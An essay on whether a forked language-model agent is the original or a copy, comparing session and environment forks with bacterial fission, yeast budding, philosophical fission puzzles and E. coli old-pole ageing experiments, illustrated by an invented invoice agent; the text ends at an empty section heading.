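# Binary Fission or Budding: Which Copy of a Running Language-Model Agent Is the Original?

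## What is copied when a running agent is forked

A language-model agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop. On each turn, the software sends the model a record of the work so far. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, for example to read a file or submit a payment, and the software carries out the request and adds the result to the record. These agents repair code, operate websites and run IT systems, often over many steps. Almost everything that distinguishes one running agent from another is stored data, so an operator can duplicate an agent in the middle of its task. Programmers call both this operation and the resulting copy a fork. After a fork, the source and each copy are branches that share one history up to that moment and continue separately.

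Biologists distinguish two common ways for one cell to become two. Most bacteria reproduce by binary fission, in which the mother cell splits into two daughter cells (Pląskowska, Makowski and colleagues, 2023, *Binary or Nonbinary Fission?*). The daughters are roughly equal, and neither is the parent. In budding, which is how baker's yeast reproduces, a new cell grows out of the surface of a parent cell, and the parent is still there after the new cell separates. The separation leaves a "bud scar" on the mother and a "birth scar" on the daughter (*Cellular organization in lab-evolved and extant multicellular species*). The difference between fission and budding is partly one of degree. Budding creates a clear distinction between parent and offspring and splits age-related damage unevenly between them, whereas binary fission divides the cell's components "more symmetrically" (Isaksson, Conlin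 and colleagues, 2021, *The Consequences of Budding versus Binary Fission on Adaptation and Aging*).

Forking an agent could be like binary fission, which leaves two equal successors and no original. It could also be like budding, where one branch is still the agent that existed before, with its name, credentials and task, and the other is its offspring. To choose between these descriptions, we need some idea of what the agent consisted of before the fork.

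### The parts of a running agent

The model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which are fixed by training and usually stored on a provider's servers. The harness is the software around the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, describes the harness as the layer that provides the tools and manages what the model sees.

A fork does not copy the model's weights. The model retains nothing between calls, and harnesses commonly maintain continuity by resending the previous messages with each request, according to *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026). Two branches of an agent therefore send their separate records to the same weights, as unrelated agents also do, so having the model cannot make one branch the original.

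The server does hold a cache for each conversation, which stores its calculations over the text it has already processed. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports that this cache can reach 11 GB for a single Claude Code session running a large model. It classes the cache as "performance state", which an operator can discard and recompute, whereas other state must survive a pause for the agent to continue correctly. Even when two branches have separate records, cached state from one can affect the other. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) cite an audit of seven families of open-weight models in which cached state from an abandoned branch changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the request did not contain the discarded text. Rebuilding the cache removed every failure. They expect the problem mainly on servers that keep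 a session's cache after the branch has ended.

The record is the session, a saved conversation with its own session ID. It contains the user's prompts and every tool call, result and response. The model may not see all of this on a given turn, because the harness replaces older parts with a summary when a conversation grows too long. Anthropic warns that instructions from early in the conversation can get lost. Many agents also have memory files, which hold notes that outlast a session. Claude Code loads up to the first 200 lines or 25 KB of one such file whenever a session starts.

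The things the agent acts on are separate from these records. A coding agent acts on a working directory of files and the programs running there, while an agent that uses the web acts on open pages and browser sessions. Some work may be in progress at any moment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists, among the things a harness tracks, which subtasks are complete and which tool calls have been sent but have not yet returned a result.

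It is harder to say whether credentials and approvals are part of the agent. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that open outside services, and an approval is a person's permission for a particular action. Together with budgets, they make up the agent's authority, meaning what it is currently permitted to do. Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to keep active approvals and the audit log in a separate store that the agent cannot modify, since the agent can change its files and memory, and a rollback shortens its history. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* similarly describes a hosted service in which a vault outside the agent's workspace holds the access tokens for its custom tools, and an intermediary program fetches them when given a token tied to the session. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) instead counts credentials, queues and schedules as part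 of the agent's private state, along with its memory. On that view, an agent without them is incomplete, and a careless copy of the agent includes them.

The last part is the task assignment, the record that an agent has a particular job, such as a line in a queue or a ticket with a name on it. Outsiders use identity markers like this one to recognise an agent from one day to the next. A session ID, a running process, a key or a permission grant can also be an identity marker.

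### Resuming, forking and starting a fresh helper

Resuming a session means reopening it under the same ID and adding to it. Very little of the original system has to keep running. In Anthropic's hosted service, if the harness crashes, a new one starts, uses the session ID to fetch the log, and continues from the last recorded event. The history does not branch, so there is only one candidate for being the agent.

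Forking creates that rival. Anthropic defines a fork for developers as a new session that starts with a copy of the original's history and has its own ID, while the original's ID and history stay unchanged. In Anthropic's example, an agent has analysed a program's login code. One branch then continues with the design under discussion, the other tries an alternative, and the developer can return to either. The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to the programs through which people use them, has a similar draft fork command. Its proposers wanted, for instance, to summarise a conversation without adding the summary request to it. In November 2026 they added the option of forking from an earlier point. Both specifications use the term "original" or "source" session, which sounds like budding, but the label may be only a filing convention.

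A fresh helper, or subagent, does not inherit the main agent's history. It works in its own context window, and the main agent passes it only the text of a prompt. It may also load the project's standing instructions, and it returns a summary when it finishes. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that "Fresh is not the same as independent", because the helper runs under the same credentials as its parent and, by default, on the same model. A helper can thus have much of the main agent's power, but few people would take it for the original, which suggests that shared credentials alone do not make two agents one.

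A forked session has the whole memory under a new marker, but an agent can also keep its marker and lose its working memory. In *Quine* (2026), a design that treats each agent as an ordinary operating-system process, an agent can "continue" itself by replacing its own running program. This clears the process's memory but keeps its process ID, its parent process and, by default, its mission.

Engineers also disagree about what "fork" means. Zhao and Zhao reserve the word for creating an independently governed agent with a new identity and private state. They use "replication" for running the same checkpoint twice at once. The two copies then share a lineage, or line of descent, and one of them has unique authority only if someone coordinates them. Anthropic's session fork falls between these definitions because it copies the history, as replication does, but assigns a new ID, as their fork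 does. From here on, "fork" means any copying of an agent's state at some moment so that the copy can continue separately.

### How much a fork copies

Forking a session copies the conversation but not the files. If one branch then edits a file, the change is visible to any other session working in the same directory. Two branches that began with identical histories may therefore, a few steps later, share a folder containing edits that appear in only one of their histories.

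Other systems copy the whole running environment. *BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) describes one for training agents, where many attempts at a task can start from a common point. The software briefly freezes the source and records its processes, its open files and the exact point each process has reached. It then rebuilds the same tree of processes in a container, an isolated compartment on the same machine. The copy and the source share each page of memory until one of them writes to it, and the writer then gets a private copy of that page. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same principle without special privileges on the machine. It cuts the time to clone a live chip-design session from 86.5 seconds to 1.03, which makes it practical to fork such a session many times in one job.

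The standard Linux fork makes the new process a child of the old one, so the operating system records a parent. Huang and colleagues instead describe their copy as a sibling container. Programs inside it see the same process numbers and parent-child relationships as in the source, and only the host machine assigns different numbers to the two. From the inside, this comes close to binary fission, but on the host only one of the two containers existed before the fork.

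Neither method copies external systems. Huang and colleagues close external connections at a fork and have each clone open its own, because a remote server cannot safely treat several branches as one client. If two branches shared a live connection, it would be unclear which one owned it and in what order messages came, and operations with external effects might happen twice. Restoring an earlier snapshot cannot undo such effects, and Anthropic's checkpoints likewise cannot reverse actions on remote databases and services.

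| Part of the agent | After a fork of the session, the new branch has | After a fork of the whole environment, the new branch has |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | the same weights | the same weights |
| Conversation | its own copy | its own copy, if the harness stores it inside the environment |
| Memory files | the same files | its own copy of any inside the environment |
| Working directory | the same directory | its own copy |
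| Running processes | no copies | its own copies |
| Outside connections | no copies | new ones, which it opens itself |
| Credentials | whatever the harness makes available | copies of any inside the environment, and no copy of those in an outside vault |
| Task assignment | a copy of the instructions, with one entry in the outside record | the same |

### Why someone has to know which copy is which

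The question can stay open in much everyday use. A developer who forks a session to compare two designs can keep the better one without knowing which branch was the original.

The question of which copy is the original becomes pressing when the agent holds something that forking does not duplicate. For example, a conversation may include a message in which a manager approved a payment. After a fork, both branches have that message, but the manager approved only one payment. The payment may go out twice if both branches act on the message, or not at all if each leaves it to the other. Someone has to decide which branch may spend the money, which may sign in the agent's name, and which should finish the job and report it done. If something goes wrong, an investigator also has to trace the act to a branch, and the log that both branches share up to the fork is not enough for that.

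A stable name does not solve the problem. Zhao and Zhao give the example of a directory copied to two servers. Both copies contain the same identifier, and without outside coordination they cannot both safely act as the unique continuation.

### An invented example: the invoice agent

The following case is invented, and it is deliberately simple.

A company has an agent, with session ID S1, whose job is to pay one batch of supplier invoices. The agent has a budget of 100 units and a single-use approval from a manager for one payment above the usual limit. The company's task tracker shows the job as open and assigned to S1. For the first 149 steps, the agent checks invoices against purchase orders and pays nothing.

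At step 150 an operator forks the session. By the convention above, the source keeps the ID S1 and the copy gets a new one, S2. Both branches now have a record of the same 150 steps, including the instruction to pay the batch, the figure of 100 units and the manager's approval. Outside the two records there is one bank account, one approval and one open task, which is listed under S1.

Is S1 still the agent that the manager approved, or did that agent end at step 150 and leave two successors? S1 has the old ID, but the operator's software could have assigned the IDs the other way round without changing either conversation. The more immediate question is whether each branch may spend 100 units or the two must share 100. Only one payment can properly use the approval, and it is unclear which branch may make it, or whether either may do so without asking the manager again.

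If S1 crashes at step 151, does the task pass to S2, which has everything it needs to finish except the assignment? If both branches instead keep running and pay the same supplier, someone must decide which payment was the mistake. And if a payment goes wrong because the agent misread a bank account number at step 140, before the fork, whose error was it?

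## The conceptual argument over whether the original survives division

Philosophers have argued for decades about things that divide, usually amoebas, bacteria, embryos and imaginary people. The invoice agent raises the same difficulty, because one individual exists before the division and two exist afterwards that seem to have an equal claim to be it. Babcock (2020), in *Asexual Organisms, Identity and Vertical Gene Transfer*, distinguishes three accounts of what happens when a bacterium, A, splits in two.

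On the persisting model, the original survives as one of the two products, and the other is its offspring. On the death model, the original ceases to exist and leaves two offspring. On the multiplying model, both products are the original, so one individual is in two places. Budding fits the persisting model. Binary fission fits the death model if neither product is the original.

### Counting organisms and generations

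The models give different totals for the organisms that have ever existed. Each division adds one organism on the persisting model, two on the death model and none on the multiplying model, so after *m* divisions the totals are *m* + 1, 2*m* + 1 and 1. If A divides and then both of its products divide, the three divisions give four organisms on the persisting model and seven on the death model. An observer with a microscope would see four cells in either case. The other three organisms on the death model are A and its two immediate products, which no longer exist.

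The models also differ on ancestry. Suppose A divides into B and C, then B into D and E, then D into H and I. The cells alive at the end are C, E, H and I. The table gives the number of generations between A and each of them.

| Cell | Death model | Persisting model, if A continues as B, D and H | Persisting model, if the other product is the parent each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 (C is A) |
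| E | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| I | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| H | 3 | 0 (H is A) | 3 |

On the death model, the number of generations between two cells is the number of divisions along the line connecting them. On the persisting model, a division adds a generation only where the line passes to the offspring, so the count depends on which product we call the parent. Babcock places H and I four generations from A on the death model, but only three divisions separate either from A. The paper contains a similar mistake about a bacterium that divides fifty times. If the bacterium survives each division, its fifty daughters all belong to one generation. If it does not, the last cell is fifty generations from the first, not forty-nine as the paper states. *The split-body problem*, a later essay by Babcock, correctly counts forty generations for forty splits in a similar case.

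Babcock's example of the fifty daughters is a reply to Godfrey-Smith (2009). In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith repeats an observation, made by several people before him, that if a parent produces one offspring and then dies, the result seems formally "not much different" from the parent's simply continuing. Babcock answers that the two descriptions differ formally because they put the same cell at different distances from its ancestor.

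Godfrey-Smith and Babcock seem to be measuring different things. Godfrey-Smith is right that whether a parent survived doesn't affect how many cells there are or how fast they are multiplying. Babcock is right that it does affect the number of generations. But someone who has a dated list of every division, showing which cell came from which, can work out the generations on either model. The models label that list differently but agree on which divisions happened.

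The labels can still mislead someone who is tracing descent. Babcock imagines that D changes enough to begin a new species. On the death model, D's descendants are H and I, and the new species contains D, H and I. On the persisting model, if A continues as B and D, then D is only a later stage of A. "The descendants of D" would then include C and E, which split off before the change. The same problem would arise with an agent. If a bad instruction enters an agent's memory at step 200, and the operator recalls "all copies of this agent", the recall will include copies made at step 150, which never had the instruction. To avoid this, the operator has to trace copies from step 200, because the agent's name also covers the earlier steps.

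### Why the parent cannot be both products

Elliott Sober, whose argument Babcock reports, holds that a parent necessarily ceases to exist when it divides into two identical offspring. Call the parent *b* and the offspring *a* and *d*. Suppose that *b* = *a*. The offspring are exactly alike, so any reason for saying this is equally a reason for saying that *b* = *d*. Identity is symmetric and transitive, so if *b* = *a* and *b* = *d*, then *a* = *d*. But *a* and *d* are two organisms, so this is a contradiction.

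By the logic of identity, the parent cannot be both offspring if they are distinct, but it could still be one of them. To exclude that possibility, Sober needs the further premise that nothing favours one offspring over the other. So the argument doesn't work where something relevant distinguishes them.

A defender of the multiplying model can also escape the contradiction by denying that *a* and *d* are distinct. Some biologists treat plants similarly. What look like hundreds of separate aspen trees may share one root system, and the ecologist Daniel Janzen proposed treating all the dandelions that descend asexually from one seed as a single scattered individual. Godfrey-Smith objects that if new individuals must be genetically new, then bacteria dividing in a dish are not reproducing unless they mutate, although they plainly evolve. On that view, identical twins would also be two parts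 of one person.

Mooney points out another consequence in *A Diversified Approach to Fission Puzzles*. If every amoeba descends from one ancestor, and dividing only puts an amoeba in more places, there is exactly one amoeba in the world. It is also hard to say what would unite the parts of such an individual, since one of two separated amoebas can die without affecting the other. Two branches of an agent are in the same position if they keep separate records and never communicate. Branches that shared a budget and read one another's logs would have a better claim to be parts of one agent, but only because of a connection that somebody had set up and could remove.

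### Does the parent cease to exist?

If the parent is neither product, we should be able to say what ended it. According to Babcock, David Hull wrote in 1978 that an organism ceases to exist after certain kinds of fission, such as splitting across the middle, but gave no argument for this. Hull contrasted such fission with budding in hydrozoans, the group of animals that includes hydras. Eric Olson did give a reason, arguing that an amoeba must die when it divides because division destroys its physical integrity.

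Mooney shows why more explanation is needed. If a person loses both arms and both legs at once and survives with medical help, one body has separated into five objects, and the person is still one of them. So dividing into several things isn't enough to end an organism's existence. The survivor has kept everything needed to go on living, but so has each half of a dividing amoeba.

Mooney's solution is to treat amoebic fission as a case of breaking apart, like a boulder splitting down the middle. Something that divides survives only if one of the resulting pieces is "dominant". A piece is dominant if it has substantially more than half of the original's matter or, in an organism or artefact, if it inherits the central working parts, without which the thing could not live or do its job. An octopus that loses all eight arms survives as the remainder because that piece has the vital organs. Before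 an amoeba divides, it forms two separate sets of vital parts. Each half takes one set and about half of the matter, so neither is dominant and the original does not survive.

Mooney accepts a counterintuitive consequence of this account. If an amoeba prepared to divide and one half suddenly disintegrated while the other lived on, most people would say that the amoeba had survived, but on this account it would not have, because the remaining half would be no more dominant than before.

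Some philosophers also object to the death model because a dividing bacterium leaves no corpse. That seems a weak objection, since an explosion or a fire may not leave one either. Forking an agent's session raises a more serious problem. Nothing breaks apart, and the source loses nothing it needs to continue, so Olson's and Mooney's reasons for thinking that an amoeba ends when it divides don't apply to the source. If the source ends, it must be for some other reason.

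### People who divide

Much of the philosophy of division is about people. In one standard case, surgeons transplant each half of a person's brain into a different body, and both patients wake up with the person's memories and character. Merricks (1997), in *Fission and Personal Identity Over Time*, quotes three possibilities Derek Parfit described in 1971: the person does not survive, survives as one of the two, or survives as both. Parfit found none of them satisfactory. If only one transplant had worked, most people would say that the person had survived. Parfit later asked, "how could a double success be a failure?", since it is strange to think that the person dies because the other transplant worked as well.

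Parfit concluded that identity matters less than we suppose. In his view, people who want to survive want someone in the future to have their memories, intentions and character, connected in the right way to their present ones. A person can have that relation to two successors but can be identical to at most one of them. Parfit also denied that every question about identity must have a true answer.

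This distinction helps with the invoice agent. Either branch could finish the job from the record it inherited, so in that respect the fork is a double success. The manager's single-use approval is more like identity, because the two branches cannot both have all of it. Parfit's argument does not help decide which branch should have it.

David Lewis tried to keep the idea that identity is what matters. On his view, a person extends through time as well as space, and has earlier and later stages as parts. If somebody divides, there were two people all along, who shared their early stages and then separated. Babcock compares this to a road that is both Route 23 and Washington Avenue until it forks. The 2020 paper pairs the multiplying model with Lewis's view, but they match only loosely, since on the multiplying model there is one individual after the division, whereas Lewis counts two before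 it.

Lewis's account is consistent, but it gives odd counts. If every dividing amoeba was already two amoebas, division never produces a new one, and Mooney points out that the number of amoebas must have peaked around the time they first evolved. Lewis could reply that we should count overlapping people as one for as long as they share their stages. Even so, the number of individuals present today depends on whether any of them divide later. On this account, if the operator forks the invoice agent at step 150, two agents were checking invoices at step 149, and if the operator decides against it, only one was, so a manager could not use the count to set a budget per agent.

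On Robert Nozick's "closest continuer" view (1981), a later thing is the same as an earlier one if it grew out of the earlier one, is sufficiently like it, and is closer to it than any rival is. If two rivals tie for closest, neither is the original. This gives the death model for perfectly symmetrical division and the persisting model otherwise, and a small difference between the copies can be enough for the original to survive.

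The view would probably favour S1 in the case of the invoice agent, because S1 has the old session ID and the assignment in the task tracker. But that depends on how we measure closeness, and Nozick's general scheme doesn't specify which factors count or how much. Someone who cares only about the content of the two conversations would call it a tie.

The usual objection is that a thing's survival should not depend on what happens to something else. If the operator had deleted S1 immediately after the fork, S2 would have been the closest continuer, and so the original agent, although nothing in S2 would be different. Mooney reports that many philosophers find this implausible for organisms, and he designed the dominance test to avoid it. That test compares each piece with the original and ignores the other pieces.

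The objection seems weaker if being "the original" is more like holding a position than being a particular body. Whether someone inherits a house can depend, without any mystery, on whether an older sibling is alive. If we are asking which branch should have the invoice job, the answer can reasonably depend on which other branches exist.

### Identical twins and the size of an asymmetry

Philosophers disagree about whether the original embryo survives when identical twins form. The twins come from a single fertilised egg that divides into two embryos. This can happen as early as the second day and at least as late as the ninth or tenth. Skrzypek's *What Happens When the Zygote Divides?* lists twelve accounts of what happens to the original embryo. On the "fission option", it dies and leaves two new ones. On the "budding option", which Skrzypek prefers, some cells separate to form a new embryo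 while the original repairs itself and survives.

Each option has odd consequences. On the fission option, every pair of identical twins has a sibling, or perhaps a parent, who died within days of conception. On the budding option, one twin is a few days older than the other and is also its parent. Skrzypek accepts this, but adds that nobody can tell which twin is the parent, and that even if we could, parental duties should be left to the twins' own mother and father.

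The main objection to budding is the same premise that Sober needed, that if the embryos are exactly alike, it seems arbitrary to call one the original. Skrzypek offers several replies. The original may have a soul, which stays with one twin. It may have a "haecceity", a property of being that very individual, which has nothing to do with what the individual is like. Or there may be no informative conditions for being the same individual over time, so we should not expect to find a difference that explains why one twin is the original.

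*Must Objects Which Undergo Fission Cease to Exist?* (2026) also rejects the argument from arbitrariness, both for twins and for split-brain transplants. If it is right, logic does not force us to accept the death model even for a perfectly symmetrical division. But this does not help anyone identify the original in a particular case. If only a soul or haecceity that leaves no trace distinguishes the original, a bank deciding which of two branches to obey is no better off than if there were no original.

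Skrzypek ends with some doubt, suggesting there may be no single answer for all twins. Perhaps the original ends when the division is truly symmetrical and survives when it is not. That seems sensible, but the answer then depends on which asymmetries count, and not every difference does. The two embryos may differ in their epigenetics, the chemical settings that affect which genes are active, but this doesn't show that either of them was there first. A mutation doesn't show this either. Babcock notes that if only one daughter cell has a mutation, the mutant could be the parent, though we may feel tempted to call it the offspring.

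Age is a more appealing criterion. When a rod-shaped bacterium divides, each daughter has one old end and one new end, and biologists often treat the daughter with the older end as the mother. Babcock argues that an older piece of cell wall makes a cell the parent only if it is linked to something that matters to the cell's life, such as ageing. Biologists have tested for such a link, with conflicting results. The age of the DNA does not distinguish the daughters, because each daughter molecule has one old strand and one new strand.

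Mooney's dominance test gives a more principled answer. If one cell leaves an eight-cell embryo, the original survives as the other seven, which have most of the matter. If the embryo splits four and four, the original does not survive. The test will not satisfy everyone, but it explains why only some differences matter. A difference matters if it shows that one product has kept most of the original or the parts the original runs on.

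On this test, a session ID looks rather like an old piece of cell wall. It shows which record existed first, but an agent can work just as well under a new ID. Working credentials are closer to a vital organ, since an agent that pays invoices can't do its job without access to the bank account. If S1 keeps that access and S2 never gets it, we have a better reason to call S1 the original than the session ID alone provides, but we lose that reason if both have access.

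### Copying compared with dividing

The comparison so far depends on forking being a kind of division, which is doubtful. A dividing cell splits its material between its daughter cells, whereas forking leaves the source agent intact and creates a copy.

Parfit imagined a machine that scans a person on Earth, destroys the body and builds an exact duplicate on Mars. If the machine works as people hope, the person has travelled to Mars. If it fails to destroy the body on Earth, there are two candidates for being the original person. Mooney thinks that the machine only ever makes copies, and that the person on Mars is a replica in either case. The replica lacks an "immanent" causal connection to the person on Earth, roughly one that runs within a single thing, as when a body's condition at one moment produces its condition at the next.

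Session forks resemble the faulty machine because the source is still there and a duplicate has appeared elsewhere. If Mooney is right about the machine, the source is the original and the new branch is a copy, so a fork is not a puzzle about fission.

But an agent's ordinary existence also consists largely of copying, since the harness resends the record on every turn. If copying a record always breaks identity, then an agent that has crashed and resumed is no longer the same agent, and perhaps no agent survives from one turn to the next. If copying a record can preserve identity, then S2 also has a claim to be the original. S1 still has an advantage because it continues from the same stored log while S2 continues from a duplicate, but this difference is much smaller than the one between a living body and a replica on another planet.

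How the fork happens also matters. When an operator clones a whole running environment, the source's processes carry on after a brief pause, while the software has to rebuild the clone's. That is a fairly strong reason to call the source the original. But an operator can also save a checkpoint, shut the agent down and start two agents from the checkpoint. Neither agent continues a running process and neither came first, so this kind of fork is the closest to binary fission.

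### Reproduction without shared matter

The philosopher of biology James Griesemer defines reproduction in a way that would exclude all of these cases. His definition, as quoted by Godfrey-Smith, is "multiplication with material overlap of propagules with developmental capacity". A propagule is a part of the parent that becomes the offspring, such as a bud or an egg. Material overlap means some part of the offspring was once part of the parent. Development means the offspring must grow into something that can itself reproduce.

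Babcock illustrates the two conditions with sheets of paper. A photocopy contains no part of the original sheet, so there is no overlap. If you cut a sheet in half, both halves are made of the original, but neither develops the ability to make more sheets. Dividing bacteria and budding yeast meet both conditions.

A forked agent seems to lack both material overlap with its source and development. Normally the copy consists of new marks on a storage device, and none of the source's physical material goes into it. Griesemer (2000), in *Development, Culture, and the Units of Inheritance*, distinguishes things that develop out of reproducing material, such as the cells of a body, from things made anew out of whatever material is there, such as a turtle's nest in beach sand. A copied session is more like the nest. It also doesn't need to develop, because it has the source's whole record from the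 start and an operator can fork it again immediately.

The first failure has an exception. When a cloned environment shares memory pages with its source until one of them writes, some of the clone's memory was physically part of the source. If the source writes to a shared page first, the source gets a new copy of that page and the clone keeps the old one. If physical material decided which branch was the original, the answer could differ from page to page depending on which program happened to write first, and nobody who runs an agent would want to settle the question that way.

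Godfrey-Smith rejects both of Griesemer's conditions as general requirements. His main example is retroviruses such as HIV. The virus causes an infected cell to copy the viral genes into the cell's DNA, and the cell later makes new virus particles from its own materials. Except by accident, no part of the parent virus ends up in its offspring, yet retroviruses have clear lines of descent and evolve quickly. Godfrey-Smith calls this "formal reproduction" because the parent determines the offspring's form without supplying its matter.

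The closest biological parallel to a session fork may be another of his examples, the LINE transposon, a kind of "jumping gene". The cell transcribes the gene into RNA, and proteins encoded by the gene write a DNA copy of that transcript elsewhere in the genome. The old gene stays where it was. As in a session fork, the new copy shares no matter with its source, and machinery belonging to a larger system does much of the copying.

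Godfrey-Smith's position seems better for tracing agents. Descent requires only that one thing came from another and that we can tell roughly where each begins and ends. A fork meets both conditions whether or not any matter passes between the branches. Godfrey-Smith also counts fission as reproduction even though no parent continues, so we can record which branches came from a fork without first deciding whether it was fission or budding.

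After a cell divides, one product may be identifiable as the parent because it is larger, has the older parts or bears a scar. When software copies a conversation record exactly, the two resulting conversations contain no such evidence. Any asymmetry lies in how the branches run and in their relations to things outside them, such as which one continues in the original process or holds the ID, credentials and task assignment.

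The operator of the invoice agent can choose some of these relations at step 150, such as which branch keeps access to the bank account, whereas nobody chooses which daughter of a bacterium gets the old end. If only S1 keeps access, the fork is budding for the purpose of paying invoices. If the operator withdraws the old access and gives each branch a new budget of 50 units, the fork is much closer to binary fission. The multiplying model would fit best if both branches drew on a single budget of 100 units and recorded every payment in one ledger, so that neither could spend what the other had already spent.

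## Experiments on parent and offspring cells in bacteria and yeast

Biologists long thought that when a bacterium divides down the middle, neither half is the parent. In some other single-celled organisms, the parent is obvious. *Cellular senescence, rejuvenation and potential immortality* describes how the aquatic bacterium *Caulobacter crescentus* attaches to a surface by a stalk and produces swimming offspring, quickly at first, then more and more slowly until it stops dividing and dies. Baker's yeast also ages as it produces buds. In both species, the offspring has to grow or change form before it can divide. According to *Aging and Death in E. coli* (2005), biologists concluded from such cases that a single-celled organism can age only if it divides into a parent and a smaller offspring, so cells that split evenly do not age.

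Ageing can help us tell whether cell division in a species produces a parent and an offspring. All cells accumulate damage, such as misfolded proteins. If a dividing cell shared its damage equally, the two resulting cells would be in the same condition, and neither would be older in any way that mattered. If one kept more of the damage, it would decline while the other started fresh, and we would have some reason to call the first one the parent.

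### Old poles and new poles

*Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*) is a rod-shaped gut bacterium. When a cell divides, each daughter has an old end, or pole, and a new one made from the wall that divided the mother. A pole can last for many divisions, so an observer who follows a cell can count the age of its older pole in divisions. The observer must first wait two divisions, because nobody knows which end of the starting cell was older.

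The pole is useful to track because its cell wall changes very little. Cells share their DNA and lipids evenly between the daughters, but wall material stays in the pole where the cell made it. Anything else that moves slowly and lasts a long time could also build up there.

Stewart, Madden and colleagues (2005), in *Aging and Death in an Organism That Reproduces by Morphologically Symmetric Division*, used this to look for ageing in *E. coli*. They put cells that made a fluorescent protein on nutrient gel and photographed them every two to four minutes for up to six hours. Each starting cell grew into a flat colony of up to 500 cells. Software reconstructed the family trees of 94 colonies, containing 35,049 cells in total, and recorded which daughter got the old pole at each division.

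The main test compared sister cells, which have the same surroundings because they are born together in the same place. In 7,953 pairs, the sister with the old pole grew 2.2% more slowly on average. A cell's growth rate fell by about 1% of its initial value each time it kept the old pole again, while growth sped up for at least three divisions in lines that kept receiving new poles. Old-pole cells also produced 3.1% less offspring biomass. The sixteen cells that stopped growing had tended to spend more divisions as the old-pole cell. Stewart and colleagues concluded that the old-pole cell is "an aging parent repeatedly producing rejuvenated offspring".

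These differences between averages are small. When two sisters divided at measurably different times, the new-pole sister divided first in only 54% of cases. Someone who saw one pair without knowing which cell had the old pole could do little better than guess which was the parent. If the 1% decline continued linearly, an old-pole cell would stop growing after about 100 divisions, but the experiment followed no cell through more than seven consecutive old-pole divisions.

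### Two experiments that seemed to disagree

Five years later, Wang, Robert and colleagues (2010), in *Robust growth of Escherichia coli*, followed cells for much longer. They built a device, the "mother machine", with thousands of dead-end channels slightly wider than a single cell. The cell at the closed end of a channel cannot move, so one of its poles stays against the wall through every division. Its descendants push towards the open end, where a current of fresh medium washes them away. This let the researchers watch the same old pole for hundreds of generations.

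The old-pole cells showed no decline in growth over 200 generations. One of the strains had also been used in the 2005 experiment, but under different conditions.

| | Stewart and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the cells grew | On a pad of nutrient gel | In narrow channels with a constant supply of fresh liquid |
| Average doubling time | 28 minutes | About 21 minutes for the same strain |
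| Period of observation | Up to 6 hours | 72 hours |
| Generations in the growth analysis | Up to 9 | About 10 to 200 |
| Growth of the cell that kept the old pole | Fell by about 1% per division | Stayed constant |
| Death | 16 cells stopped growing, mostly ones with more old-pole divisions | Death rate rose with age in both normal strains |

People usually cite the second experiment as evidence against ageing, so the last row is easy to overlook. Wang and colleagues also studied a mutant that cannot switch on the cell's emergency response to DNA damage. The mutants died at a constant rate of 2.7% per generation, as expected if deaths were random. Normal cells died less often, but their risk rose as they got older. In one normal strain, the old-pole cells also failed to divide and grew into long filaments more often after about 50 generations, but their daughters did not. Wang and colleagues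 inferred that the old-pole cell accumulates something harmful that does not slow its growth. Both experiments therefore showed a difference between the old-pole cell and its offspring, but only one showed a difference in growth rate.

In 2011, Camilla Rang, Annie Peng and Lin Chao reanalysed data from both experiments. Chao concluded that the two were "really demonstrating the same thing", as quoted in the university news report *Do Bacteria Age?* (McDonald, 2011). According to Łapińska, Glover and colleagues (2019), in *Bacterial ageing in the absence of external stressors*, the reanalysis found that old-pole daughters in the mother machine took longer to divide than their new-pole sisters. They also took longer than their mother had, but only if the mother was itself a new-pole daughter. Division slows when a line of cells begins to keep the old pole, then levels off at the slower rate.

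*Cell aging preserves cellular immortality in the presence of lethal levels* estimates that the old-pole daughter receives 63% of the mother's damage and the new-pole daughter 37%. Suppose, for simplicity, that every cell gains one unit of damage between birth and division. A cell born with *D* units then has *D* + 1 when it divides, and its old-pole daughter starts life with 0.63(*D* + 1). In a line that always inherits the old pole, the load stops changing when *D* = 0.63(*D* + 1), at about 1.7 units. In a line that always inherits the new pole, it stops changing when *D* = 0.37(*D* + 1), at about 0.59 units.

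Both lines can thus continue indefinitely, with the old-pole line carrying nearly three times as much damage. When a cell leaves the new-pole line and begins to keep old poles, its load at successive births goes from 0.59 to 1.0, 1.26 and 1.42, and after ten divisions it has made 99% of the rise to the old-pole line's steady level. Wang and colleagues left out the first ten generations to make sure they were measuring steady growth. If the calculation is roughly right, this also removed nearly all of the decline that the earlier experiment had measured.

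Proenca, Rang and colleagues (2018) tested this prediction in *Age structure landscapes emerge from the equilibrium between aging and rejuvenation*. In the mother machine, lines of old-pole cells kept a doubling time of about 23.1 minutes for 53 to 60 generations. The predicted time for new-pole lines was 21.4 minutes, but the channels lose new-pole cells too quickly to check this, so the researchers also used a wider chamber that retains both kinds. There, old-pole lines settled at 20.6 minutes and new-pole lines at 19.5. When an old-pole mother produced a new-pole daughter, the daughter's line sped up towards the new-pole rate over the following generations. When a new-pole mother produced an old-pole daughter, the daughter's line slowed towards the old-pole rate.

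The old-pole cell is therefore an "ageing parent" only in a limited sense. It declines for a while and then remains slightly slower than its offspring, perhaps for hundreds of divisions. An observer can still tell the two apart, but the difference does not keep growing.

Chao explains the advantage of unequal division with bank accounts. A million dollars at 8% earns the same in the first year as two accounts of $500,000 at 6% and 10%. The two accounts together hold $400 more after the second year and about $33,000 more after ten years, because the money at 10% compounds faster. A bacterial population likewise grows faster if some cells get most of the damage.

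### Could something else explain the difference?

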